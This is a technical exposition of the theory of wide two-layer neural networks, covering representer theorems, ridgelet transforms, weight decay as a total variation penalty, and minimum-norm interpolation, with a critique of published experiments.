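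Results of this kind are known as representer theorems. *Understanding neural networks with reproducing kernel Banach spaces* (Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues, 2021) derives one for a broad class of infinitely wide two-layer networks and notes that it limits how much overparameterisation the training problem can require. The theorem covers unbounded hidden weights because each unit is multiplied by a function that becomes small when the hidden weights are large. *A Lipschitz spaces view of infinitely wide shallow neural networks* (Bartolucci, Carioni and colleagues, 2024) recovers this theorem as a special case. It shows that multiplying by this function is equivalent to a penalty that grows with a unit's distance from a fixed reference point, and that without it a nonzero minimiser may not exist. It also proves that, for noiseless data, minimisers have convergent subsequences as N grows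 and the penalty vanishes.

For a fixed training set, a network can reach the optimum in the infinite-width limit by placing all its units at N or fewer positions. Its parameter distribution is then concentrated at those positions, whereas the limit in the 2021 theorem is a function spread over the whole region. Other minimisers may have more positions, but none has evenly spread hidden weights.

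The spikes are harder to find than the ridge solution. In ridge regression with fixed hidden weights, the prediction combines N kernel functions centred at the known training inputs. In the total variation problem, Bach notes, the positions of the N spikes are not known in advance. Finding the best unit to add is a non-convex problem, and for ReLU and threshold units it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The calculation above therefore describes the theorem's minimisers, which training may not reach.

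### One kernel or a union of kernels

Fixing the hidden weights also restricts which functions a network can represent with a finite norm. Bach compares two norms on functions. The first is the smallest total variation of any ν that produces the function. The second is the smallest root-mean-square coefficient under a fixed probability distribution of hidden weights, which is the norm of the kernel method that random features approximate. By Jensen's inequality, the second norm is never smaller than the first, and it can be infinite when the first is small. For example, a single hidden unit with output weight 1 has a total variation norm of at most 1, but in general no square-integrable coefficient function over the other units reproduces it.

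For example, in the cosine network with hidden weights uniform on |a| ≤ A, every square-integrable coefficient function gives an output that is square-integrable over the real line. The output of a single unit, √2 cos(2πx), is not square-integrable because it oscillates forever without decaying, so no such coefficient function can produce it.

*A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2018) relates networks with frozen hidden weights to those with optimised hidden weights through a union of function spaces. Each probability distribution π of hidden weights defines a kernel and a space of functions with finite norm under it. The union of these spaces over all π is called Barron space, after Andrew Barron's work on approximation by networks. Freezing the hidden weights restricts a network to one of these spaces, while optimising them makes the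 others available too, so E and colleagues call two-layer networks an adaptive kernel method.

They define a family of norms by minimising (∫ |γ|^p dπ)^(1/p) over both γ and π. The calculation above shows that the corresponding spaces are all the same, although they describe the spaces as shrinking when p increases. With π = |ν|/‖ν‖, the coefficient |γ| equals ‖ν‖ everywhere, so its p-norm is ‖ν‖ for every p. Once the hidden weights are free, the norm therefore does not depend on p, and the L2 penalty loses the property that made it select the ridgelet transform.

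E and colleagues illustrate the difference with a target that is a single unit. Its norm is 1 if π can adapt and infinite if π is uniform. They estimate numerically how fast the population risk for this target falls with the sample size N. In input dimensions 10, 100 and 1,000, the risk falls roughly like N^(−1.18), N^(−1.23) and N^(−1.02) for the two-layer network, and like N^(−0.50), N^(−0.35) and N^(−0.14) for kernel ridge regression with the uniform distribution. The kernel method's slowdown in high dimensions is what one would expect from the target's infinite norm under uniform π. However, this target is the most favourable case for the network, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to other targets.

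### The cosine example with free hidden weights

This example uses the earlier cosine target with standard Gaussian inputs, the activation √2 cos(2πt) and β = 0.1. The hidden weights can now move as well, within |a| ≤ 2, so C₀ = 4.

Try a parameter distribution with a single point mass w at (1, 0). The network output is √2 w cos(2πx). Under the Gaussian distribution cos²(2πx) averages ½, so the objective is

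½ (1 − √2 w)² + (0.1/4) w².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = √2/2.05, or about 0.69. The output is 0.976 cos(2πx).

To see that no other parameter distribution does better, we can use the condition that all the mass must lie where |γ| is largest. By the ridge equation, γ(a, b) is proportional to the average of the residual times the output of a unit at (a, b). The residual is 0.024 cos(2πx), so γ(a, b) is proportional to

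[ exp(−2π²(a − 1)²) + exp(−2π²(a + 1)²) ] cos(2πb).

Its absolute value is largest at a = ±1 with b = 0 or b = ½, up to negligible error, and the point mass lies at one of these four positions. Units at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) compute the same function, and units with b = ½ compute its negative, so any division of the total absolute weight of 0.69 among the four positions is optimal if the weights at b = ½ have the opposite sign to those at b = 0.

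The table compares this optimum with the evenly spread solution. The middle row has the same parameter distribution as the evenly spread solution, and hence the same output, but its hidden units are placed in proportion to |ν|.

| Hidden weights | Mean squared error | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.0555 | 0.0946 | 0.1501 |
| Same function, λ proportional to \|ν\| | 0.0555 | 0.0164 | 0.0719 |
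| Jointly optimal | 0.0003 | 0.0119 | 0.0122 |

Moving the units without changing the function halves the objective, and the joint optimum reduces it to about a twelfth of its original value. Moving even 1% of the mass from the uniform distribution to (1, 0) and solving for the coefficients again lowers the objective from 0.150 to about 0.135.

Sonoda and colleagues argue that a near-optimal solution resembles the ridgelet transform regardless of the training process. This is true only when comparing coefficient functions for the same evenly spread hidden weights. Here, a network with all its weight at one position achieves a far lower objective.

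The two networks differ in the functions they compute as well as in their parameters. With evenly spread hidden weights, the output's amplitude falls from 0.80 at x = 0 to 0.04 at |x| = 3. The single unit's output has an amplitude of 0.976 everywhere, including where there are almost no inputs.

The amplitude of the single unit also depends on the size of the region. It is 1/(1 + β/C₀), where C₀ = 2A. With A = 20 it rises to 0.9975, and as A goes to infinity with β fixed, the shrinkage disappears. In the 2021 theorem, by contrast, the factor p/(β + p) remains however large A becomes.

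## Trained networks compared with the predicted distribution

Global minimisers of the training objective do not have evenly spread hidden weights, but gradient training may not reach a global minimiser. Sonoda and colleagues therefore compared scatter plots of trained parameters with heat maps of the ridgelet transform, first in 2018 and again in 2021. The inputs were uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. Because they were one-dimensional, each hidden unit could be plotted as a point (a, b), coloured by its output weight c.

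### The ten-pointed star

In the main example of the 2018 preprint, Sonoda and colleagues trained 1,000 tanh networks of 10 units each on 1,000 noisy samples of sin 2πx. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size of each weight. The 10,000 trained units formed a ten-pointed star, as did a ridgelet transform of the same data.

The star's shape can be explained by assuming that ρ is odd and that the sine wave continues over the whole line. The transform is then cos(2πb/a) multiplied by a function of a alone. Its peaks lie on the lines b/a = −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, which pass through the origin and form the star's ten arms. A tanh unit is steepest at x = b/a, so on these lines its steepest point coincides with a steepest point of the sine.

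Every odd ρ gives the same lines, so the star gives little evidence of which ridgelet transform the networks approach. The heat map used the second derivative of the Dawson function as ρ, whereas the 2021 theorem requires ρ = σ. The training loss also had no penalty, so it did not favour one exact solution over another. A network with only ten tanh steps can fit the sine well only if those steps lie on the sine's slopes, and this alone could produce the star.

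The preprint covers nine other datasets, ReLU units and a second optimiser. Stronger label noise blurred the scatter plots but barely changed the transform. For two rapidly oscillating targets, training often failed and the plots were noisy.

Sonoda and colleagues also chose the width separately for each dataset and removed units with extremely large or small output weights before plotting. They explain that when a network is too wide, most hidden weights stay near their starting values and obscure the pattern. This seriously limits the plots as evidence about the infinite-width limit. The hidden weights of the remaining units cluster along lines, whereas the 2021 theorem assumes they are evenly spread.

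### The four experiments of 2021

For the ridge-regression paper, Sonoda and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 units for each target and pooled the 100,000 units. They used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001. The activations had period 1, and they drew all initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1. They used 1,000 noiseless examples for each target except the last, which had 10,000. This time the heat map used the network's own activation, so ρ = σ.

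The first experiment fits sin 2πx with Gaussian bump, tanh and ReLU activations. For tanh, the theory predicts the lines of the star. The Gaussian bump is even, so the cosine in the transform becomes sin(2πb/a), and the lines move to the peaks and troughs of the target, at b/a = ±¼ and ±¾. ReLU has both an even and an odd part, so its predicted pattern is a mixture of the other two. These line positions are calculated without the periodic copies of each unit, which matter when a is large. In all three cases, output weights of each sign were concentrated where the heat map had that sign.

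The trained units stayed near the origin, while the heat map repeats in b with period 1. The missing repetitions are consistent with the heat map, because b and b + 1 describe the same unit. Sonoda and colleagues attribute the difference to the error term Δ_A of Theorem 3.3, but Δ_A corrects the coefficients on an evenly covered region and does not affect where the units lie.

The second experiment uses ReLU units and the target exp(−(x − μ)²/2) with μ = −½, 0 and ½. Shifting a function by μ changes its transform from R[f](a, b) to R[f](a, b − aμ) (the paper prints b + aμ), so the pattern should shear, with each point moving by aμ in the b direction. Sonoda and colleagues report that the scatter plots clearly show this shear. The prediction is only approximate here because the bump is much wider than the data, which are cut off at x = ±1 for every μ. For μ = 0, the target has fallen only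 to 0.61 at those points.

The third target is a square wave, the sign of sin 2πx, again with ReLU units. If f jumps by J at x₀, the derivative of R[f] with respect to b contains the term (J/a) σ(ax₀ − b). This term has a kink where b = ax₀, so the heat map should show a line through the origin with slope x₀. The jumps at −½, 0 and ½ and the two ends of the interval give five such lines, and the periodic activation adds parallel copies. The scatter plot shows a few lines. The weight decay is 0.001 in the text but 0.01 in the figure caption.

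The last target is sin(2π/x), which oscillates faster as x approaches 0. It crosses zero at x = 2/k for every whole number k ≥ 2 and at the corresponding negative points, so the lines should crowd around b = 0. Sonoda and colleagues saw dense lines. The text and caption give the same two conflicting values of weight decay.

### How much the resemblance shows

Sonoda and colleagues compared the trained and predicted distributions only by eye. They did not measure a distance between them or repeat the experiments at increasing widths, so the simulations provide no direct evidence of convergence.

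The same patterns could appear long before training reaches a minimum. The heat map at (a, b) is, up to a constant, the average of y_i σ(ax_i − b) over the training examples. The gradient of the training loss with respect to an output weight contains the same average, but with the residual y_i − g(x_i) in place of y_i. The initial output weights have mean zero, so the initial outputs g cancel when averaged over many networks. On average, the first steps of training therefore add a multiple of the heat map to the output weights.

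With a general input density p, this average estimates R[pf], whereas the theorem predicts R[pf/(β + p)]. The experiments all used uniform inputs, which make both proportional to the transform of f on the interval. They therefore could not test the theorem's most distinctive prediction, that the shrinkage varies with the input density.

The penalty was too weak to produce much shrinkage. The theorem requires it to scale with width, but Sonoda and colleagues did not scale it. If we treat weight decay as the coefficient on the squared output weights, a decay of 0.001 with 100 units and |a| ≤ 1 corresponds to β = 0.00002. At that value, the predicted shrinkage for the ReLU is about 0.2%, or 2% with a weight decay of 0.01. The decay also applied to the hidden weights, which the theorem leaves unpenalised.

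Such a weak penalty removes null components slowly. In the usual implementation, these settings shrink a weight by one part in 100,000 per step. The data do not affect the null components of the random initial output weights, so these would take about 100,000 steps to fall to 37% of their initial size.

The hidden weights hardly moved from where they started, so the range of a was small. In a cosine network with |a| ≤ 1, the ridgelet transform of sin 2πx on the interval gives an output with only 58% of the target's squared size. With almost no penalty, the best coefficients would have to make up the difference, so they would not be close to R[f]. Sonoda and colleagues interpret the lack of movement as the lazy regime. Because the weights hardly moved, the even spread came from the initialisation, and the experiments do not show that optimisation would produce it.

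Pooling many small networks averages out random differences between them but keeps any bias they share, so it is not equivalent to training one wide network. With a single training example, for instance, the coefficient α is y/(k + β), where k depends on the random hidden units. The average of 1/(k + β) over small networks is larger than its value at the average k, so pooling more networks of the same width would not remove this bias.

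The simulations show that output weights can have the signs the transform predicts when the hidden weights stay almost fixed. This is much weaker than the paper's claim that the simulations confirm its main results.

### Sampling hidden weights from the transform

The ridgelet transform can also be used before training, to choose the hidden weights. In *Nonparametric Weight Initialization of Neural Networks via Integral Representation*, Sonoda and Murata (2013) draw these weights from what they call the oracle distribution, whose density is proportional to the absolute value of a ridgelet transform estimated from the data. They then find the output weights by linear regression. They published the method in *Sampling Hidden Parameters from Oracle Distribution* (2014). Units drawn this way all need output weights of the same absolute size, which also minimises the L2 penalty for a given parameter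 distribution.

On 201 samples of sin(2π/x), networks with 100 hidden units had the lowest training error when their hidden weights were sampled from the predicted distribution and their output weights were fitted by regression. Training all the weights with BFGS, an optimiser that uses the loss's slope and estimated curvature, gave a higher error whether the hidden weights started at random or sampled values. The gain from sampling was smaller on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With 300 hidden units and 15,000 training images, sampling and regression gave a test error of 23.0% before gradient training and 9.94% after it. Networks that started with sampled hidden weights and random output weights reached 8.30% after training, compared with 8.77% for those that started with all weights random.

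The MNIST result is weak evidence about the ridgelet transform itself. The images have 784 pixels, so the exact method would need the 784th derivative of a smooth bump function. Sonoda and Murata replaced this method with a rough approximation that picks a training image and makes the unit's weight vector parallel to it. The improvement may therefore come simply from using the data in the initialisation.

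Homma and Ohkubo (2024), in *Aspects of importance sampling in parameter selection for neural networks*, treat the method as importance sampling, which estimates an integral by averaging the integrand's values at random points, each divided by the probability density at that point. Hidden weights can then be drawn from any density v that covers the relevant region. If ρ is admissible, a network with output weights R[f; ρ](a_j, b_j)/(d v(a_j, b_j)) approximates the target without regression. In tests with 300 units drawn from a broad normal distribution, such networks reproduced only the rough shape of a sine and of sin(2π/x).

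One variant of the approximate sampler drew the length of a from a normal distribution, and another drew b from a normal distribution. Both variants, followed by regression, started with much lower errors than random initialisation on sin(2π/x) and MNIST. But with further training, random initialisation reached the best MNIST accuracy after about 1,000 steps, then started to overfit.

Computing the transform on a grid takes time exponential in the input dimension. Yamasaki, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum Ridgelet Transform*, give a quantum algorithm whose running time grows only linearly with the dimension. It applies to a discrete version of the network, in which inputs and hidden weights are whole numbers modulo a prime. Measuring the resulting quantum state returns one hidden unit at random, with probability proportional to w²/(w² + Δ), where w is the unit's suitably scaled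 coefficient in the ridge-regression solution and Δ is a chosen constant. All units with large coefficients are therefore about equally likely. An ordinary computer then trains the output weights.

Yamasaki and colleagues tested the sampling on an ordinary computer, with one-dimensional inputs, P = 127, a sine target and up to 120 draws. The training error was up to ten times lower than with uniformly drawn hidden weights. Their theoretical guarantee is far weaker because it requires about 590,000 draws, while the full network has only 127² = 16,129 units. The speed-up in high dimensions would require a fault-tolerant quantum computer.

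In these one-dimensional examples, the transform locates useful hidden units. This fits the earlier finding that extra units help most where |γ| is largest, but it doesn't show that training moves units there.

### A quantitative test

A better test would use inputs that are not uniform. The earlier example with a cosine target, Gaussian inputs and β = 0.1 is suitable because the possible answers then have different shapes. Each has a peak at a = 1, b = 0:

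| Coefficient function | Height of the peak | Distance in a to half height |
|---|---|---|
| R[pf], the direction of the first training steps | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| R[pf/(β + p)], the limit in the theorem | 2.12 | 0.14 |
| R[f], with no shrinkage | 14.1 | 0.03 |

One part of the test would draw the hidden weights uniformly from |a| ≤ 2 and one period of b, freeze them, and scale the penalty as the theorem requires. The kernel formula gives the optimal output weights exactly from N linear equations, so even a width of 100,000 takes little compute. The test would measure the mean-square distance between these weights and γ* at the positions of the units, for a range of widths and sample sizes. At large widths, the average of this distance should stay below the earlier bound of about 22/N. The theorem's premises hold in this case, so a higher average would point to an error in the code or the proof.

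The more informative part would start from the same hidden weights but train them too, keeping them in the region. Learning rates should grow in proportion to the width, because otherwise the hidden weights would move less as the network widens. The average of cos(4πb) over the units is a simple measure of whether the hidden weights stay evenly spread. For uniform hidden weights at a width of 10,000, it is within about 0.01 of zero. It equals 1 at the joint optimum, where every unit has b = 0 or b = ½.

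The theorem describes the trained network if this average stays near zero and the objective settles near 0.150, but not if the average rises and the objective falls towards 0.012. Repeating the run with weight decay on the hidden weights as well would show how much this departure from the theorem affected the 2021 simulations.

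## Weight decay on both layers

The 2021 simulations applied weight decay to both the hidden and output weights, as is usual. With ReLU units this changes the penalty, because minimising the squared weights of both layers amounts to minimising the total variation norm of the parameter distribution. As the penalty vanishes, the network approaches a function with the smallest such norm among those that fit the data, and many functions can share that minimum.

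### From squared weights to total variation

Let the penalty on one unit be ½(c² + ‖a‖²), where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a, and leave the offset b unpenalised for now. The ReLU satisfies σ(tz) = tσ(z) for any t > 0, so replacing (c, a, b) with (c/t, ta, tb) does not change the unit's output. The penalty becomes ½(c²/t² + t²‖a‖²), which has its smallest value, |c|‖a‖, when the two terms are equal. In a network that minimises the penalised loss, every unit therefore has |c| = ‖a‖, and the total penalty is the sum of |c_j|‖a_j‖ over all units j.

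We can rescale each hidden weight vector to length 1, which gives the unit output weight c‖a‖ and position (a/‖a‖, b/‖a‖). If ν is the measure that places mass c‖a‖ at each unit's position, the penalty is its total variation norm ‖ν‖. The tent network of the first section has a = 1 in all three units, so its penalty is 1 + 2.5 + 1 = 4.5. Changing the middle unit to c = −√2 and a = b = √2 lowers this to 4, which is the total variation norm of the tent. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) gives the general version, in which the smallest total variation that represents a function equals the smallest sum of |c_j|‖a_j‖ over finite networks. The argument fails for tanh and for the periodic activations of the 2021 theorem because they do not scale this way.

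Weight decay on both layers needs no adjustment for width. If we split a unit into k copies and divide all its weights by √k, each copy contributes 1/k of the output and 1/k of the penalty, so the totals don't change. The objective therefore determines at most ν, and not the hidden-weight distribution λ. Penalising only the output weights leads to the square of the same norm and also fixes how many units belong at each position.

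At a minimum of the regularised loss, the average of c_j² + ‖a_j‖² over the d units is 2‖ν‖/d. As d grows, the distribution of the pairs (c_j, a_j) therefore converges to a point mass at zero, whatever the target. The raw weights carry almost no information in this limit, so a useful limit has to use the rescaled positions.

In one dimension, a rescaled unit has a = 1 or a = −1, and its output bends at one point t, where it adds c to the change of slope. In the limit, the second derivative f″(t) therefore gives the total output weight of the units that bend near t, and it replaces the ridgelet transform. For the target sin 2πx, most of the weight lies near the peaks and troughs. If the slope of f is zero somewhere, the smallest total variation is ∫ |f″(x)| dx. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* extends this formula to any input dimension.

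### Letting the penalty vanish

Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, minimise

(1/2N) Σ_i (y_i − g(x_i))² + (β/2) Σ_j (c_j² + ‖a_j‖²)

over all the weights, plus an unpenalised constant in the output. The labels are noiseless, y_i = f(x_i), and the inputs may be unbounded if their lengths have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Write [f] for the cost of f, meaning the smallest total variation of any ν that produces it up to a constant. Theorem 2.1 assumes that [f] is finite and that, as N grows,

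β → 0, d → ∞, βd → ∞ and β√N / log N → ∞.

The penalty must therefore vanish, but more slowly than both 1/d and (log N)/√N. With probability one, any sequence of global minimisers then has a subsequence whose network functions converge uniformly on every bounded region. The limit equals f wherever there are data, and its norm is no larger than that of f. Any other function that agrees with f on the data would have produced the same labels, so the limit's norm is no larger than that function's either, which makes the limit a minimum-norm interpolant.

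The theorem also bounds the error. With probability at least 1 − 1/N² and up to smaller terms, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

[f]² E‖x‖² / d + [f]² (E‖x‖ + s²) (log N)/√N + β[f],

where s² describes the tails of the inputs. The first term comes from using only d units, the second from having only N examples, and the third from the penalty. For example, β = N^(−1/4) and d = √N satisfy all the conditions, and the bound is then of order N^(−1/4). So the network can have far fewer units than examples, and the width does not have to go to infinity first.

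Dividing the objective by β gives (risk)/β plus the penalty. Some network with d units has a penalty of at most [f] and a squared error of order 1/d. The minimum of the divided objective therefore exceeds [f] by at most a constant times 1/(βd), which tends to zero under the condition βd → ∞.

The condition on the sample size is unnecessary for noiseless labels. The proof uses it to exclude limits that differ from f on the data. If such a limit had population risk ε, the training risk would be at least ε minus a term of order (log N)/√N. This lower bound is positive for large N, so the training risk divided by β already goes to infinity as β vanishes. Without noise, β can therefore go to zero arbitrarily fast relative to N. The paper also covers a fixed training set, where d → ∞ and βd → ∞ lead to a minimum-norm interpolant of the N points.

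The error bound can be very loose. If a network interpolates the labels at N evenly spaced inputs on the unit interval with minimum norm, the difference between the network and f is zero at every input, and the second derivative of that difference has total absolute mass at most 2[f]. Between two neighbouring inputs a distance h apart, the size of the difference is at most h/4 times the absolute mass of its second derivative there. The mean squared error is therefore at most about [f]²/(4N³). For [f] = 2 and N = 1,000 this is 10⁻⁹, while (log N)/√N is 0.22. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) treats the same question on a ball in any dimension, for powers of the ReLU. It bounds the error in terms of the fill distance, which is the largest distance from any point of the ball to the nearest input, and proves a matching lower bound.

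### Why only subsequences converge

The proof of Theorem 2.1 relies on Γ-convergence, a notion of convergence from the calculus of variations for sequences of objectives. Objectives F_N Γ-converge to F if two conditions hold. First, whenever θ_N → θ, the values F_N(θ_N) do not end up below F(θ) in the limit. Second, every θ has at least one sequence θ_N → θ along which these values do not end up above F(θ). Now suppose that θ_N minimises F_N and converges to θ*. The first condition implies that F(θ*) is no larger than the limit of the minimum values, and the second implies that this limit is no larger than F(θ) for any θ. So θ* minimises F.

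The earlier example of two identical units, whose output weights u and v have to add up to 1, shows how this works. The divided objective is

(1 − u − v)²/β + |u| + |v|.

As β → 0, the Γ-limit of the objective divided by β is |u| + |v| on the line u + v = 1 and infinity elsewhere. The division matters because the undivided objective tends to (1 − u − v)², which is zero on the whole line, so every point on the line minimises it.

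For small β, the minimisers are all pairs of non-negative u and v with u + v = 1 − β/2. As β goes to 0, they approach the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and every point on this segment minimises the limiting objective. A sequence of minimisers could keep alternating between points near the two ends and never converge, but it is bounded, so every subsequence has a convergent subsequence. With an L2 penalty, the minimisers would converge to the midpoint.

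A network function of cost Q has slopes of at most Q, so the functions in a sequence of bounded cost cannot oscillate arbitrarily fast, and some subsequence converges. All the limits equal f where there are data, so the whole sequence converges there. In regions without data, different subsequences can have different limits.

### A target with a gap

Suppose f(x) = |x| and there are inputs on both sides of zero, but none with |x| < 1. The slope has to rise from −1 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, so every way of filling the gap has ∫ |f″(x)| dx ≥ 2, with equality exactly when the slope never falls, i.e. when the filling is convex. Park and colleagues use this example because all convex fillings have the same penalty of 2. The table lists three of them, with their penalties when the offsets are also included.

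| Filling for −1 < x < 1 | Where the network bends | Cost with free offsets | Cost with penalised offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | at 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (x² + 1)/2 | evenly between −1 and 1 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 1 | at −1 and 1 | 2 | 2.83 |

With free offsets, the limiting parameter distribution can thus have all its mass at a single bend, at two bends, or spread over the whole gap. Measures that are optimal under a total variation penalty need not have finite support, as the second row of the table shows, although *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* states that they do. Representer theorems guarantee only that some minimiser has finitely many units.

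Even among minimum-norm solutions, fixing the function does not always fix ν. The third filling continues to max(|x|, 1), which equals both

max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 1) + 1 and max(0, x + 1) + max(0, 1 − x) − 1.

Both networks cost 2, and they have no unit in common.

### Penalising the offsets

Offsets are usually called biases, and many implementations of weight decay include them. The rescaling argument then turns ½(c² + ‖a‖² + b²) into |c| times the length of the combined vector (a, b). For a one-dimensional unit that bends at t, this is |c|‖a‖√(1 + t²). Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, show that the cost of a function is then

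∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx,

and that this weighting makes the minimum-norm interpolant unique, with few bends. In the example above, the factor √(1 + x²) is at least 1 and equals 1 only at x = 0. The cost is therefore 2 only for |x| itself.

The bend need not be at the origin. If the target is |x − ½|, again known only for |x| ≥ 1, the unique answer bends at ½, where the two known lines meet. The outer lines fix the average position of the bends, and since √(1 + t²) is convex in t, spreading the bends around this average increases the penalty. Park and colleagues remark that bends occur only at the origin or at data points, which this example contradicts.

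*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) uses a version of the result in which the network also has an unpenalised linear term. The interpolant then has at most one bend between neighbouring inputs. Its parameter distribution is still not quite unique, because replacing a unit at (a, b) with one at (−a, −b) changes the output by a linear function, which the unpenalised term can cancel.

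A penalty on the offsets also keeps them from diverging. Suppose all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and y = x. The network max(0, x + R) − R fits these data exactly for every R ≥ 1, and if offsets are not penalised, its penalty is always 1. R can therefore grow without bound along a sequence of minimisers, and the parameter distribution then has no weak limit. The functions still converge to x on the whole line. Under Park and colleagues' definition, this limit has penalty 2, because representing it exactly takes two units. This contradicts their theorem that the limit never has a larger penalty than its competitors. The theorem holds if a linear function of slope s is assigned penalty |s|.

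For a fixed width, *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves the elementary result that as weight decay on all parameters vanishes, the minimisers stay bounded and their limit points have the smallest norm among all parameter settings with minimal loss.

### Convergence of the parameter distributions

Theorem 2.1 concerns functions. For the measures themselves, the closest result is Theorem 7.2 of Bartolucci and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on Lipschitz spaces. They start at infinite width and minimise the training risk plus

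β ∫ (1 + ‖(a, b)‖^p) d|ν|(a, b), with p > 1.

For ReLU units and p = 2, this penalty is weight decay in another form. A unit with output weight c has penalty |c|(1 + ‖(a, b)‖²), which is at least 2|c|‖(a, b)‖, with equality when (a, b) has length 1. The penalty is therefore twice that of weight decay on all parameters, including the offsets, and every minimiser has its units on the unit sphere.

The exponent p has to exceed 1 because of how the ReLU scales. Moving a unit with output weight 1 from a position of length 1 to one of length R in the same direction, and dividing its output weight by R, leaves the network function unchanged. But the total variation becomes 1/R, so the measure converges weakly to zero as R grows. With p = 1 the penalty is 1/R + 1, which keeps falling as R grows, so no minimiser exists unless the zero network is optimal. With p > 1 the penalty is 1/R + R^(p−1), which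 eventually rises. It is smallest at R = 1 for p = 2 and at R ≈ 8 for p = 1.1.

The theorem uses a Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm to measure distance. For a measure whose positive and negative masses are equal, this norm is the smallest total of mass times distance needed to move one onto the other. If the masses differ, we move the surplus to the origin and add its size to the total. The earlier example with mass 1 at 0 and mass −1 at 1/d has norm 1/d. For minimisers of this penalty, convergence in the norm implies weak convergence. It also implies that the network functions converge uniformly on bounded regions, because moving a ReLU unit changes its output at most in proportion to the distance moved.

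Theorem 7.2 assumes noiseless labels and a well-specified model, meaning that some measure with finite penalty produces the labels. For the square loss, inputs and labels also need finite moments of some order above 2. With probability one, as N → ∞ and β → 0, a subsequence of the minimisers converges in this norm to a measure with the smallest penalty among those that fit the data. The proof compares each minimiser with a fixed exact solution ν*. The minimiser's penalty is at most that of ν*, and the set of measures with bounded penalty is compact when p > 1, so a subsequence converges. The limit fits the data, and its penalty is also at most that of ν*. Since ν* could be any exact solution, the limit has the smallest penalty among them.

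β can vanish at any rate, which agrees with the observation that Theorem 2.1 needs no condition on the rate in N. The assumption of infinite width is also mild. For a fixed training set, some minimiser has at most N units, so a network of width d ≥ N that minimises the weight-decay objective is, after rescaling, a minimiser over all measures. The theorem therefore covers global minimisers of finite networks whose width is at least the sample size.

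In the gap example, with penalised offsets and no free linear term, the only measure with penalty 2 that fits |x| for |x| ≥ 1 has mass 1 at each of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Every convergent subsequence has this measure as its limit, so the whole sequence converges to it.

### What optimisers find

An optimiser may not reach a global minimiser, so Park and colleagues trained networks on problems whose minimum-norm solutions they knew. For the target |x|, they used networks of width 200 and 15 evenly spaced inputs between 1 and 2, together with their negatives. They compared gradient descent with and without momentum, Adam, and L-BFGS. They set the weight decay to 0, 0.002 or 0.005 and multiplied a standard random initialisation by 0.5, 1 or 5.

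With small initial weights and no weight decay, the solutions were close to |x|. Larger initial weights or more weight decay moved them towards max(|x|, 1). When the initial weights were scaled by a factor of 5 and there was no weight decay, the solutions were often not convex, so they did not have minimum norm. Weight decay corrected this but raised the final loss from about zero to about 0.0002 and 0.001 at the two weight decay settings. The choice of optimiser mattered much less than the initialisation and the weight decay. At width 1,000 the runs varied less, and plain gradient descent tended to find functions with few bends, while the other optimisers spread the curvature over the gap.

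The second test has a target that is 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ball. In odd dimensions from 3 upwards, exactly one radially symmetric function fits this target with minimum norm. Park and colleagues trained networks of width 12,000 in 3, 15 and 31 dimensions and averaged their outputs over directions. The averages matched the exact solution only after it was stretched radially by factors of about 1.05, 2.55 and 3.5, chosen by eye. Stretching by a factor divides the norm by that factor. In 31 dimensions the exact solution is practically zero beyond a radius of 0.4, so stretching it by 2.5 would hardly affect its fit to the target, but stretching it by 3.5 does. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the solution more than its scale.

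In 31 dimensions without weight decay, training with Adam produced a function that resembled the minimum-norm solution, with much the same radial shape as the other optimisers gave. The parameters did not resemble that solution's, since ½ Σ_j (c_j² + ‖a_j‖²) reached about 1,600, roughly ten times its value for the other optimisers. Networks with frozen hidden weights gave a different function, smooth at the origin where the minimum-norm solution has a cone-shaped peak.

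Recent work proves that gradient descent keeps the norm small in special cases. For orthogonal inputs, *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) bounds the norm it reaches by a quantity of order √N, the same order as the minimum. This order is natural because, with N orthogonal inputs of length 1, one unit can fit all the positive labels and another all the negative ones, and for standard Gaussian labels their combined norm is about √(2N). Other work studies flat minima, where the loss changes little when the network's weights do. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) shows that flatness bounds a weighted total variation, with a weighting that depends on the training data. Where that weighting is small, this guarantee is weaker than the one weight decay gives.

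### Noisy labels

With noise in the labels, the speed at which β vanishes becomes important. Let y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i, where the noise has standard deviation τ, and compare the trained network g with f. Since g minimises the objective, and ignoring the error from finite width,

(1/2N) Σ_i (g(x_i) − f(x_i))² + β[g] ≤ β[f] + (1/N) Σ_i ε_i (g(x_i) − f(x_i)).

The last sum measures how well the difference between g and f can match the noise. Up to logarithms, it is at most of order τ([g] + [f])/√N. If β√N / log N → ∞, as in Theorem 2.1, the penalty outweighs this term. The penalty on g then ends up no higher than that on f, and the limit is the same as without noise. This condition makes the theorem robust to noise, though it is unnecessary when the labels are noiseless.

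If β goes to zero first, the network interpolates the noise. With N inputs on the unit interval, neighbouring labels differ by about τ over a distance of about 1/N. The slope changes by about τN at each of the N inputs, so the total variation of ν is at least of order τN². The parameter distributions cannot converge weakly, because a weakly convergent sequence has bounded total variation.

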